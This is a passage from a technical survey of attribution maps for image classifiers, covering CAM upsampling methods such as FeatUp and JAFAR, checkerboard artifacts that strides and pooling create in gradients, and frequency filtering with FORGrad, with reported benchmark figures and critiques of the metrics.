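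Combining layers can reduce the noise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces RefineCAM, which enlarges the maps of an early layer and of deeper ones to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps a high score only if it scores high in every layer's map. The paper tests RefineCAM with ARCC, a combined measure that rewards a good ROAD result, compactness, and stability when the map is used to mask the image. With Grad-CAM++ on an early layer, RefineCAM raised the average ARCC score from 0.37 to 0.51 on a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on a small Swin transformer. With LayerCAM, the average changed much less, from 0.52 to 0.55 on the ResNet-18 and from 0.30 to 0.27 on the Swin transformer. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 tends to make a map more compact, which ARCC rewards whether or not the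 map is more accurate.

A finer map from an early layer may also depend only weakly on the class. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score among the existing methods it tested, but that LayerCAM's map changed little when the classifier's weights were replaced with random numbers. This is probably because LayerCAM's own weights are never negative. A sum of many channels with random positive weights looks much like their plain sum, so the map shows where the layer is active, which is often on the object.

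The same paper found that its finer, multi-scale map scored worse than most other methods on deletion in medical images, and attributes this to the scattered holes that such a map produces. *DD-CAM* (2026) reports a similar conflict between measures for LayerCAM, whose maps were more compact than those of the paper's own method but had a higher average drop.

### Changing the kernel

Kim and colleagues' Extended-CAM multiplies each activation in VGG-16's last grid by its own gradient. It then enlarges the result with their Gaussian kernel, which smooths the map but adds no detail. On PASCAL VOC, Extended-CAM had an average drop of 21.9 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for Grad-CAM.

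Most of that lead came from the width of the maps. When Kim and colleagues kept exactly the top half of the pixels for every method, the lead shrank from 25 points to 8. They used this stricter version to test the kernel with three ways of weighting the cells:

| Weights | Average drop, bilinear | Average drop, Gaussian | Average increase, bilinear | Average increase, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
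| Grad-CAM | 47.9 | 43.6 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6 | 47.8 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Each cell's own gradient | 79.2 | 39.9 | 4.0 | 20.7 |

The Gaussian kernel helped Grad-CAM a little, made Grad-CAM++ slightly worse and halved the average drop for cell-by-cell gradients. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that averaging the gradients already smooths a map, so the Gaussian smooths it a second time, whereas cell-by-cell gradients still need smoothing.

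The map with the worst result, 79.2, has the same cell scores as HiResCAM. Keeping only the highest-scoring half of such a spotty map may cut the photograph into fragments. The results are therefore better evidence that this test favours smooth maps than that the Gaussian has the right width. A narrower Gaussian (standard deviation 20 pixels) gave results similar to Grad-CAM's, but a full comparison would need a range of widths, including some above the fitted 32 or 33 pixels.

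### Training a decoder to find the object

*F-CAM* replaces interpolation with a decoder, a second network that turns the classifier's features into a map the size of the image. Its purpose is to locate objects without training on hand-drawn boxes or outlines. Training works as follows:

1. Train the classifier, then freeze it.
2. Compute the ordinary CAM of each training image's true class and enlarge it.
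3. Treat the pixels above an automatic threshold as probable object and the lowest-scoring pixels as probable background.
4. In each round, draw one pixel at random from each group and train the decoder to label both correctly. Drawing so few keeps the decoder from copying the coarse map.
5. Add a penalty for giving different labels to nearby pixels of similar colour.
6. Add a term that pushes both the object and the background to cover a large area.

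The colour penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{t} S_t^\top W (1 - S_t),$$

where $S_t$ lists every pixel's score for label $t$ (object or background) and $W_{ij}$ is large if pixels $i$ and $j$ are close together and have similar colours. A border between object and background is cheapest where the colour changes, so the decoder learns to put it there.

An ablation on CUB, a set of bird photographs, measured the effect of each component. Scores are the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than half, averaged over three networks. Ordinary CAMs scored 63.9 percent. Training the decoder on sampled pixels raised the score to 79.8, adding the colour penalty raised it to 83.2, and then adding the size term raised it to 86.5.

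Even the largest gain, which used no explicit colour or size term, doesn't come purely from the classifier's decision. The decoder has access to early features, which follow edges in the photograph, and it learns from thousands of bird photographs where a bird usually ends. If the CAM marks only the head, the decoder can fill in the body. *F-CAM* treats maps that cover only small, distinctive parts as incomplete, which is right for localization. But if a classifier identifies a species from the head alone, a map that marks only the head is the correct attribution.

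The decoder often located the bird even when the classifier named the wrong species. With VGG-16 and Grad-CAM as the starting point, the decoder's boxes matched the bird in 87.5 percent of the test images, while the classifier named the right species in only 24.8 percent. The decoder also produces a single object map rather than one for each class, so it could outline the animals in the photograph of the dog and the cat, but it couldn't show which pixels counted towards "tiger cat".

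### Upsampling the features

*FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the network's features before any class scores enter the calculation:

1. Make slightly altered copies of the image by padding, zooming, cropping or flipping it, and run the frozen network on each. A shift of a few pixels moves the picture relative to the patch grid, so each copy gives slightly different features.
2. Generate a candidate feature map $F$ with a vector for every pixel of the original image.
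3. Apply the same alteration $t$ to $F$, then shrink it to the network's grid with a learned blur $D$.
4. Compare the result with the features $f(t(x))$ that the network actually computed, and train the system to reduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( \frac{1}{2s^2} \big\lVert f(t(x)) - D(t(F)) \big\rVert_2^2 + \log s \right).$$

Here $T$ is the set of alterations, and $s$ is a learned estimate of uncertainty that lets the system give less weight to features it can't reproduce.

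Two methods generate $F$. The fast one, joint bilateral upsampling (JBU), enlarges the features in several steps. At each step it averages neighbouring features, giving more weight to neighbours that look similar in the photograph. The slower "implicit" method trains a small network for each image to map a pixel's position and colour to its features.

The CAM test used ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. Each method enlarged the features from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224, or as close to that size as memory allowed, and a linear classifier then scored every position. To compute the average drop, the test kept the half of each photograph that scored highest on the map and blurred the rest.

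| Features | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14 × 14 | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Bilinear | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| From an enlarged image | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| FeatUp, JBU | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, implicit | 8.84 | 5.60 |

Both versions beat bilinear interpolation slightly. The implicit version's advantage in average increase is about 14 images out of 2,000. Enlarging the image did worst, which is a reason for caution about CAMERAS, although CAMERAS averages several sizes and drops copies that change the prediction.

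Later upsamplers are faster or more general. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) computes each pixel's features as a weighted average of the network's original features. An attention layer sets the weights by comparing the photograph at that pixel with a mixture of image and network features at each cell. During training, the upsampler learns to predict the features of a full-size photograph from those of a copy shrunk by a factor of two to four.

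The Grad-CAM test used a ViT-B/16 and 2,000 correctly classified photographs, and kept only the pixels with a positive score. ADCC is a combined score that is higher when the average drop is low, the marked area is small, and the map stays the same when recomputed on the image masked by it.

| Upsampler | Average drop | Average increase | Share of image marked | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 18.5 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
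| SAPA | 8.5 | 32.7 | 69.6 | 55.4 |
| FeatUp, JBU | 15.3 | 24.0 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 30.9 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

SAPA, an older upsampler, scores best on average drop and average increase, but its maps leave 70 percent of the image visible. JAFAR scores best on ADCC, largely because its maps highlight less of the image. The ranking therefore depends on how much a metric penalizes large highlighted areas.

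Two other upsamplers get their outlines or their training from outside the network being explained. *LoftUp* (2025) trains on targets sharpened with masks from separate segmentation models. *FaCT* (2025), which uses LoftUp in its measure of explanation quality, found that LoftUp's features have a baseline similarity even between unrelated images, and that subtracting the average features reduced it. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) offers a single upsampler for any vision network, with no retraining for each one.

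### Whether the outline comes from the model

For JAFAR, you can calculate what the photograph contributes. Let $a(x,p)$ be the weight that pixel $x$ gives to cell $p$, and $\alpha_k$ the weight of channel $k$ in a CAM or Grad-CAM. Before any ReLU, the score at pixel $x$ is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \sum_p a(x,p)\, f_k(p) = \sum_p a(x,p) \underbrace{\sum_k \alpha_k f_k(p)}_{M(p)} .$$

$M(p)$ is the ordinary coarse map, so for given channel weights, JAFAR blends the same 196 cell scores as bilinear interpolation, with a kernel that changes from pixel to pixel. The kernel doesn't depend on the class. FeatUp's JBU version has the same form because it also only averages features.

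The main objection to guided upsampling can be set out in four premises:

1. The network's evidence for a class, as the coarse map records it, has no detail finer than a cell.
2. A guided upsampler distributes the scores within and between cells according to edges and colours in the photograph.
3. Those edges are there whether or not the classifier uses them.
4. Localization tests compare the map with the object's outline, which follows the same edges.

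If all four hold, an upsampler can produce a crisp outline that did not affect the prediction, and the map will still score better on a localization test because of it. Jalwana and colleagues make the related argument that a map sharpened with outside information is no longer based purely on the model.

*FeatUp* itself supports the second premise, reporting that fine detail improved dramatically when the implicit version was given the photograph's colours. The first premise is too strong for that version, because the altered copies give it extra information from the network. It also doesn't apply to CAMERAS, which uses no edge guidance.

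Defenders can reply that training ties the new features to the network. FeatUp's features must reproduce what the network computes for dozens of shifted copies of the image, and JAFAR's must predict what it computes for a larger image. The new features can also replace the old ones. In *FeatUp*, a linear classifier trained to label regions from the original coarse features had an average overlap of 47.4 percent on the implicit version's features, compared with 42.4 percent on bilinearly interpolated ones. Average drop also improved, although that test doesn't use the object's outline.

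This reply shows that the features aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show where the outline comes from. FeatUp's loss compares features only after $D$ has blurred them, so the photograph and a preference for smoothness largely determine any detail that the blur removes. Region labels follow edges in the photograph, just as object outlines do. Average drop is also weak evidence. When Domeniconi and colleagues tested several measures of map quality against known correct maps, average drop correlated least with the truth on both data sets. A mask that follows an object's edges may also score well because it leaves a whole, natural-looking object for the network to classify.

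Domeniconi and colleagues' own data set is a nearly decisive test. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded cartoon backgrounds that were equally likely for every class. The networks reached about 99 percent accuracy, so any score on the background is almost certainly wrong. But the shape's outline defines the class, so an upsampler that only traced edges would do well on this test.

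A test that separates the two explanations needs an object whose outline is irrelevant to the class. For example, every image could contain the same car in a random position, and the class could depend on a faint, soft-edged patch of stripes that lies half on the car and half on the road. Swapping the car for another object should not change the class score, which would confirm that the network ignores the outline. A map that follows the network's evidence would highlight the patch on both sides of the car's edge, while one that follows the photograph would stop at the edge or spread over the rest of the car.

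Another test takes less work because it needs no new classifier. The experimenter draws an extra line through the object in the photograph, checks that the line doesn't change the network's class score, and gives the edited photograph to the upsampler while keeping the network's features fixed. The coarse map is the same with and without the line, so any new edge in the fine map must come from the photograph.

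## How strides and pooling put grid patterns into gradients

The input gradient has a score for every pixel, so it doesn't need to be enlarged. But gradient maps of convolutional networks often contain a fine checkerboard pattern that isn't in the photograph. The layers that halve the resolution cause this pattern because they discard values on the way from the image to the class score, and the gradient has to pass back through these layers to reach the pixels.

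The same layers also distort the signal in the forward pass, through aliasing. The distortion in the backward pass is called imaging, and the two affect an attribution map differently.

### Dropping samples on the way forward

A convolution with stride $d$ gives the same result as running the convolution with stride 1 and then keeping only every $d$th value along each axis. Suppose the stride-1 convolution produces a row that alternates between 5 and 1. With a stride of 2, only the 5s remain, so the row looks constant. If the image moves by one pixel, only the 1s remain. This is an example of aliasing, because the stride has turned the highest-frequency pattern the row could hold into the lowest-frequency one.

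Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, give the general formula for two dimensions. Along one axis, let $V$ be the spectrum before sampling and $V_\downarrow$ the spectrum after it, with $f$ in cycles per sample of the smaller grid:

$$V_\downarrow(f) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} V\!\left(\frac{f+k}{d}\right).$$

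The term with $k = 0$ is the original slow variation. The other terms are faster waves that have the same frequency after sampling, so the spectrum folds onto itself. For frequencies $f$ between −½ and ½, nothing folds if $V$ is zero wherever $|f| \ge 1/(2d)$ cycles per sample of the larger grid, which is the Nyquist limit of the smaller one. With a stride of 2, this requires every wave to be longer than four samples of the larger grid.

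A convolution can meet this condition by learning weights that blur its input, but not if it is 1 × 1, because it then multiplies every frequency by the same number. When a ResNet block halves the resolution, its skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output, usually does so with a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 2. In *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020), Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues found that aliasing had its most severe effects there.

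Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, compared the spectra before and after each of the seven sampling steps in a ResNet-34. They counted a frequency as aliased if a folded component contributed more than a tenth of the largest amplitude. By this measure, roughly half of all frequencies were aliased. For most of these, several components overlapped and could no longer be separated within the channel.

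Aliasing doesn't seem to reduce the network's accuracy much. The aliased share was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs. In a second experiment, a small ResNet distinguished 400 wave patterns with 99.2 percent accuracy, although more than half of its internal frequencies were aliased. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the many channels hold enough redundant information to compensate.

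Aliasing may still slightly reduce accuracy. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.5 to 77.2 percent by adding a fixed blur only to its strided skip connections. Adding blur to every convolution lowered accuracy, to 61.5 percent in the worst case. A fixed blur therefore helps where the network can't learn its own filter, but elsewhere it removes fine detail the network needs.

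Aliasing doesn't explain the checkerboard, because a stride puts a grid into the gradient even in a purely linear network, where the gradient is the same for every image. In a real network, aliasing affects the gradient only indirectly, by changing which ReLUs are active and which values max pooling selects.

### Inserting zeros on the way back

Let $x_n$ be the inputs of a strided convolution along one axis, $w_j$ its weights and $y_m = \sum_j w_j \, x_{dm+j}$ its outputs. Let $g_m$ be the derivative of the class score $S$ with respect to $y_m$. Input $n$ enters output $m$ with weight $w_{n-dm}$, so by the chain rule

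$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_n} = \sum_m g_m \, w_{n - dm}.$$

This inserts $d - 1$ zeros between neighbouring values of $g$ and convolves the result with a kernel, as enlarging a coarse map does. Here, the network learned the kernel's weights for a different purpose.

In terms of frequency, inserting zeros turns the spectrum $G$ of the incoming gradient into $G(df)$, which repeats every $1/d$. The weights then multiply it by their own spectrum $W$:

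$$D(f) = W(f)\, G(df).$$

The repeats are false copies, as in an enlarged map, and they stay in the gradient unless $W$ happens to be small at their frequencies. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, likewise attributes periodic artifacts in backward signals to inserted zeros and an uneven learned kernel.

The simplest case has $g_m = 1$ everywhere and three equal weights of 1. With a stride of 2, every second pixel lies in two windows and the rest lie in one, so the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. For a 3 × 3 window, the counts along the two axes multiply, and the interior of the gradient is

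$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Some pixels have four times the gradient of others, even though all the outputs matter equally and all the weights are equal, because the filter windows overlap unevenly. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this overlap mainly in networks that generate images, where the same operation enlarges a small grid. The paper also notes that every convolutional network performs this operation when computing gradients.

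Windows overlap unevenly whenever the stride does not divide the window's width. The windows in ResNet-50's 7 × 7 first layer also overlap unevenly, but less so because they are wider. If all the weights were equal, the input pixels would have gradients of 9, 12, 12 and 16.

*Checkerboard artifacts free convolutional neural networks* (Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, 2019) starts from an exact condition for avoiding the pattern. For a stride of $d$, the weights are split into $d$ groups, each containing every $d$th weight, and a constant incoming gradient stays constant only if all the groups have the same sum. With a stride of 2, the weights 1, 1, 1 don't meet this condition, because the outer two add up to 2 and the middle one is 1. The weights 1, 2, 1, which have the triangular shape of the bilinear kernel, meet it. A network could learn weights that meet the condition, but ordinary training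 doesn't reward it for doing so.

Patterns from several strided layers combine. If a gradient that alternates between 2 and 1 goes back through a second layer with stride 2 and weights 1, 1, 1, the result repeats every four pixels as 3, 2, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the largest value is nine times the smallest. A ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, so its gradients can contain patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The stride-1 convolutions in between can weaken these patterns, though Odena and colleagues' work on generators suggests that some usually remain.

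### Five small examples

The table shows how five layers with stride 2 pass back a gradient of 1 from each output. The last column gives the share of the squared gradient that comes from variation around the mean. This share would be zero for a smooth enlargement, since the incoming gradient is constant.

| Layer | Gradient at four neighbouring pixels | Share that is variation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution, all weights 1 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 19% |
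| 2 × 2 convolution, weights 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 75% |
| 1 × 1 convolution, weight 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 75% |
| 2 × 2 max pooling | 1 for the largest value, 0 for the rest | 75% |
| 2 × 2 average pooling | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0% |

The 2 × 2 convolution, an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* by Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), shows that a checkerboard can appear even when the stride divides the window's width. Here the stride equals the width, so the windows don't overlap and each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. With a stride of 1, each interior pixel would be multiplied by all four, and its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

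The strided skip connection in a ResNet is a 1 × 1 convolution, which gives three of every four positions no gradient. Those positions may still get a gradient through the block's main path. But in the version of ResNet-50 that puts its later strides in the first 1 × 1 convolution of the main path, both paths skip the same positions. As a result, 147 of the 196 cells in the last grid of conv4 cannot affect the output, and LayerCAM or HiResCAM on that grid would show at most 49 isolated dots. The pixels beneath the other cells can still have a gradient, because earlier 3 × 3 convolutions carry their information to the cells that the network uses.

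Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window and passes the whole gradient back to that value's position. This position depends on the image, so the result looks more like irregular speckle than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues saw both patterns and believed that max pooling caused the irregular one. When windows overlap, as the 3 × 3 windows in ResNet-50 do, one position can hold the largest value in up to four windows and receive the gradient from all of them.

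The pixel that max pooling selects can also change suddenly. If the two largest values in a window are 7.0 and 6.9, a little noise can move the entire gradient from one pixel to the other while the output hardly changes. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, traces noise through convolution, ReLU and pooling and finds that it displaces parts of the attribution map. Integrated gradients average over many versions of the image, which can even out these changes but can't remove the effect of uneven overlap between windows, because the windows are in the same place in every version.

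Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the inputs in each window. For non-overlapping 2×2 windows, the backward pass is nearest-neighbour enlargement with each value divided by four. This leaves staircase edges when the incoming gradient varies, but adds no pattern to a constant one.

### Where the high frequencies arise

Odena and colleagues linked the pattern to the network's grid in two demonstrations. The first used DeepDream, a program that follows a network's gradient to alter an image step by step. The result had severe artifacts when the image stayed in a fixed position relative to the network, and shifting the image at each step reduced them. In the second, an image generator was trained using the gradients of another network that scored its images. The generated images had a strong pattern with a period of two pixels when the scoring network began with a stride-2 convolution,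 and a very mild one when it began with an ordinary convolution.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the frequencies in attribution maps. They computed the two-dimensional spectrum of each map, averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images, and then averaged over all directions to get one amplitude per frequency. They call this curve the Fourier signature. The slope of a straight line fitted to it summarises the balance between coarse and fine detail, and a slope closer to zero means more fine detail.

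On a version of ResNet-50 called ResNet50V2, gradient methods such as integrated gradients had more high-frequency power than methods that only alter the image and record the output, such as occlusion. Grad-CAM fell in between. To find the source, Muzellec and colleagues then followed the gradient backwards, layer by layer:

- The slope jumped at each max-pooling layer between the stages of the ResNet-50 and changed little within a stage.
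- An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the jumps don't depend on what the network has learned.
- When average pooling replaced max pooling, the gradient had much less high-frequency power. The amplitude still rose at the very highest frequencies, which they suggest may come from strides.
- VGG-16 also had a jump at every max-pooling layer. Its convolutions seemed to smooth the gradient again between jumps.
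- Max pooling with a stride of 1 in VGG-16 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2. A stride of 4 made little further difference.

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max pooling is a primary source of the high frequencies. Their ResNet results don't isolate its effect, because the network with average pooling also had its strided convolutions removed. The max-pooling layers between stages in the widely used Keras version of ResNet50V2 also have a window of 1 × 1 and a stride of 2. Each window contains only one value, so these layers only drop samples. If they used that version, the jumps between its stages come from strides, not from choosing the largest pixel in a window.

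VGG-16 is a better test because its convolutions all have a stride of 1. Replacing its max pooling with average pooling at the same stride removed high-frequency power that max pooling had added, so the stride alone can't be responsible. The stride still matters, because max pooling had a weaker effect at stride 1. Both results fit the zero-insertion explanation that a stride creates the false copies and the kernel determines how many remain. Average pooling suppresses many more of them than max pooling, which suppresses very few.

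Aliasing and imaging are easily confused in experiments that change both. Arya and colleagues found severe grids in the attribution maps of B-cos networks, which are designed so that their computation for any one image reduces to a single linear transformation. The explanation multiplies that transformation by the image. The researchers attribute the grids to aliasing in the forward pass. But computing the transformation means going back through the strided convolutions, so inserted zeros would produce a grid even without forward-pass aliasing. Their remedy, a filter before sampling, affects both the forward and backward passes, so we can't tell from it which effect was responsible.

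### Whether the pattern is an error

The checkerboard is part of the exact derivative, not a calculation error. In the 3 × 3 example, a pixel in four windows has four times the influence of a pixel in one. The pattern is also not leakage in the strict sense, because exact gradients never leak.

Attackers can exploit this sensitivity. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) construct a perturbation for a strided filter that computes differences between neighbouring pixels. The perturbation targets the pixels the stride keeps and uses the discarded ones to make the change less noticeable. It changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels but drastically changes the output. They also found that networks with less aliasing were more robust to attack, though this evidence is less specific to strides because they changed the ReLUs and pooling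 layers as well.

Herdt and colleagues smoothed the backward pass at the strided convolutions and left the network itself unchanged. With DeepLift, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline image, smoothing raised the deletion scores of hidden-layer maps by 16 percent on average (higher is worse) and improved insertion scores by less than 1 percent. The checkerboard may have correctly marked the positions that the network relies on most. Another possible explanation is that deleting scattered positions disrupts a network more than deleting the same number in a block, regardless of their attribution scores.

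The pattern can be called an artifact because it follows the grid and not the picture. If a cat moves one pixel to the right, a whisker that had a gradient of 4 may now have a gradient of 2, although the evidence for "cat" is the same. Odena and colleagues write that the network is more sensitive to some pixels than others "for no good reason". The derivative is correct, but someone who uses the map to learn which parts of the cat mattered will get a wrong answer.

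A derivative can also predict larger changes poorly. For example, $f(t) = t + 0.01 \sin(1000t)$ has a slope of 11 at $t = 0$, but raising $t$ from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by only about 1. The sine term contributes 10 to the slope but less than 0.01 to the change in $f$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and averaging over perturbations suppresses them. These frequencies describe how the output varies as pixel values change, not how scores vary across the image. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a checkerboard, but it is a separate reason to ask how well a gradient predicts the effect of realistically sized changes.

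### Predicting finite changes with a smoothed gradient

Muzellec and colleagues tested this with a first-order Taylor expansion. They changed an image $x$ by $\varepsilon$ and compared the network's actual output with the output that the gradient predicted. They then removed all frequencies above a cut-off $\sigma$ from the gradient and measured the error again:

$$\zeta(x, \sigma) = \big\lVert f(x + \varepsilon) - \big(f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla_\sigma f(x)\big) \big\rVert_2 .$$

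They reported this error relative to that of the unfiltered gradient, for cut-offs from 224 (no filtering) down to 5. Even heavily filtered gradients predicted the output nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Three controls did much worse: a zero gradient, a gradient with shuffled pixels, and random noise. On ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the zero and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies carry no useful information and can count as noise.

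In the controls, the real gradient predicted better than a gradient of zero, so $\varepsilon$ was not too large for any gradient to be predictive. The position of the coarse detail also matters, since replacing the gradient with a random smooth blob gave at least twice the error of the most heavily filtered gradient on the two additional networks.

How much the test establishes about the high frequencies depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3 and 1, which smoothing turns into 2 and 2:

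| Change to the two pixels | Predicted by the true gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

If both pixels change equally, smoothing the gradient does not change the prediction. This follows from arithmetic and would hold for any network. More generally, the prediction $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f$ is a sum over frequencies, and a frequency missing from $\varepsilon$ contributes nothing, however large it is in the gradient. A test with smooth changes would therefore have favoured the filtered gradient whether or not the high frequencies were real.

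Muzellec and colleagues don't specify how they drew $\varepsilon$. If they used independent noise at every pixel, their result is more informative, because such noise contains all frequencies equally. Removing the high frequencies would then have added little to the error that a linear approximation makes anyway. Even so, random noise rarely lines up with the checkerboard, whereas an attacker can design a perturbation that does. A smoothed gradient would badly underestimate the effect of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's attack. Repeating the test with smooth, random and checkerboard-shaped changes, and reporting the three errors separately, would show which kinds of change the conclusion holds for.

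The high frequencies in a gradient may contain more than the grid pattern. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) agrees that pooling and strides cause most of the noise, but objects that a low-pass filter can only suppress high frequencies. Its own method treats an image's high-frequency band as the source of edges and fine detail. If a network recognises a tiger cat by its narrow stripes, some of the fine variation in its gradient comes from the stripes, and the Taylor test doesn't separate that part from the checkerboard.

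Whether to keep the grid pattern depends on what the map is for. Someone looking for pixels that an attacker could exploit needs the raw gradient. A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan mattered is asking about changes to many neighbouring pixels at once. For those changes, a local average of the gradient gives nearly the same prediction as the raw gradient, without the grid.

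## Removing grid patterns by filtering or by changing the network

One way to remove the grid from a gradient map is to smooth the map and leave the network unchanged, though the smoothed map may no longer describe that network. The other is to change the layers that cause the grid, which produces cleaner gradients but also a different network.

### A frequency cut-off for each network

Muzellec and colleagues, whose Taylor test suggested that the high frequencies carry little information, filter them out with a method called FORGrad:

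1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the image.
2. Take its two-dimensional Fourier transform, set every frequency above a cut-off $\sigma$ to zero, and transform back.
3. Give the filtered gradient to the attribution method in place of the original.
4. Repeat this on 1,280 ImageNet photographs with cut-offs from 224 (no filtering) down to almost nothing, and keep the cut-off with the highest average faithfulness.

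Faithfulness here means the insertion score minus the deletion score. Each combination of network and attribution method has its own cut-off. The table shows faithfulness on another 1,280 photographs, before and after filtering.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
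| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

On the ResNet-50, RISE still scored highest, at 0.41, but it took 626 seconds to explain 100 images. The filtered input gradient took less than one second, and filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds.

Filtering lowered the average score for integrated gradients on ConvNeXt from 0.11 to 0.07 on new photographs. The score can't fall on the photographs used for tuning, because the search includes the option of not filtering. The drop therefore suggests that the chosen cut-off doesn't always carry over to new photographs.

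Filtering the gradient worked better than filtering the finished map, scoring 0.37 versus 0.32 with SmoothGrad and 0.26 versus 0.22 with gradient times input. For gradient times input, a likely reason is that multiplying by the image after filtering puts fine detail back into the map. That detail comes from the photograph, as it does in guided upsampling.

FORGrad also removes much more than the grid. For gradient times input, the case that Muzellec and colleagues illustrate, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which leaves no more detail than a 20 × 20 map could hold. This removes every wave shorter than about 22 pixels, including those that come from image content such as a cat's stripes. The two-pixel checkerboard has a frequency of 112 cycles per image, so a filter aimed at it alone could have kept nearly everything else. The gains in the table therefore can't be attributed to removing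 the grid alone.

### Tuning and testing on the same score

FORGrad picks the cut-off that maximizes faithfulness, and its main result is that faithfulness goes up. Computing the final scores on separate photographs rules out a cut-off that fits only the tuning photographs, but the cut-off could still be fitted to the metric itself. If the insertion and deletion metrics favor maps simply for being smooth, the search will select a cut-off that produces smooth maps.

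To check for this, Muzellec and colleagues made 1,000 maps with a single soft blob in a random place and another 1,000 with the same pixel scores scattered randomly over the image. The blobs had an average faithfulness of −0.02 and the scattered pixels 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the input gradient. This answers the simplest version of the objection, that a map scores well just for being smooth.

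But a random blob is often in the wrong place, so the check doesn't show what smoothing does to a map that is already roughly right, where one would expect it to help most. A better control would start from random scores that are slightly higher on the object, so that they contain its location but no information about the network. It would then filter them in the same way and measure how much their faithfulness rises.

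Filtering affected the two halves of the faithfulness score, insertion and deletion, differently. In a rerun that replaced missing pixels with random noise, filtering the input gradient raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 and its deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.08 to 0.09. Of the seven gradient methods in that rerun, six improved on insertion, but only one improved on deletion and five got worse. The filtered maps were better at finding pixels sufficient for the network to recognise the class, but slightly worse at finding pixels necessary for recognition. Insertion may favour them because it starts with all pixels missing and adds them back, and a network can recognise a connected piece of a dog more easily than the same number of scattered pixels.

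Two other measures played no part in choosing the cut-off. One, μFidelity, relies on removing random sets of pixels, like the faithfulness correlation in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. It hardly changed on the ResNet-50. Muzellec and colleagues think this is because μFidelity is biased towards fine-grained maps. Their random maps support this explanation, since the scattered pixels scored 0.31 and the blobs 0.14. But the cut-off with the best μFidelity was often not the one with the best faithfulness, so the "optimal" cut-off depends on the measure used.

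The other measure is stability, the distance between the map of an image and the map of a slightly noisy copy. For the input gradient on the ResNet-50, it improved from 0.67 to 0.53. This is weak evidence, because a map that never changed would have perfect stability.

### How blurring cancels positive and negative scores

The Gaussian blur that Rao and colleagues applied to their maps is an even simpler filter and takes almost no computation. The table gives the rank correlation between the localization scores of the blurred maps and those of Grad-CAM, which measures how similarly the two rank images by difficulty. The correlation depends on the width of the blur, the attribution method and the network.

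| Standard deviation of the blur (pixels) | Integrated gradients, VGG11 | Integrated gradients, ResNet-18 | Gradient times input, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
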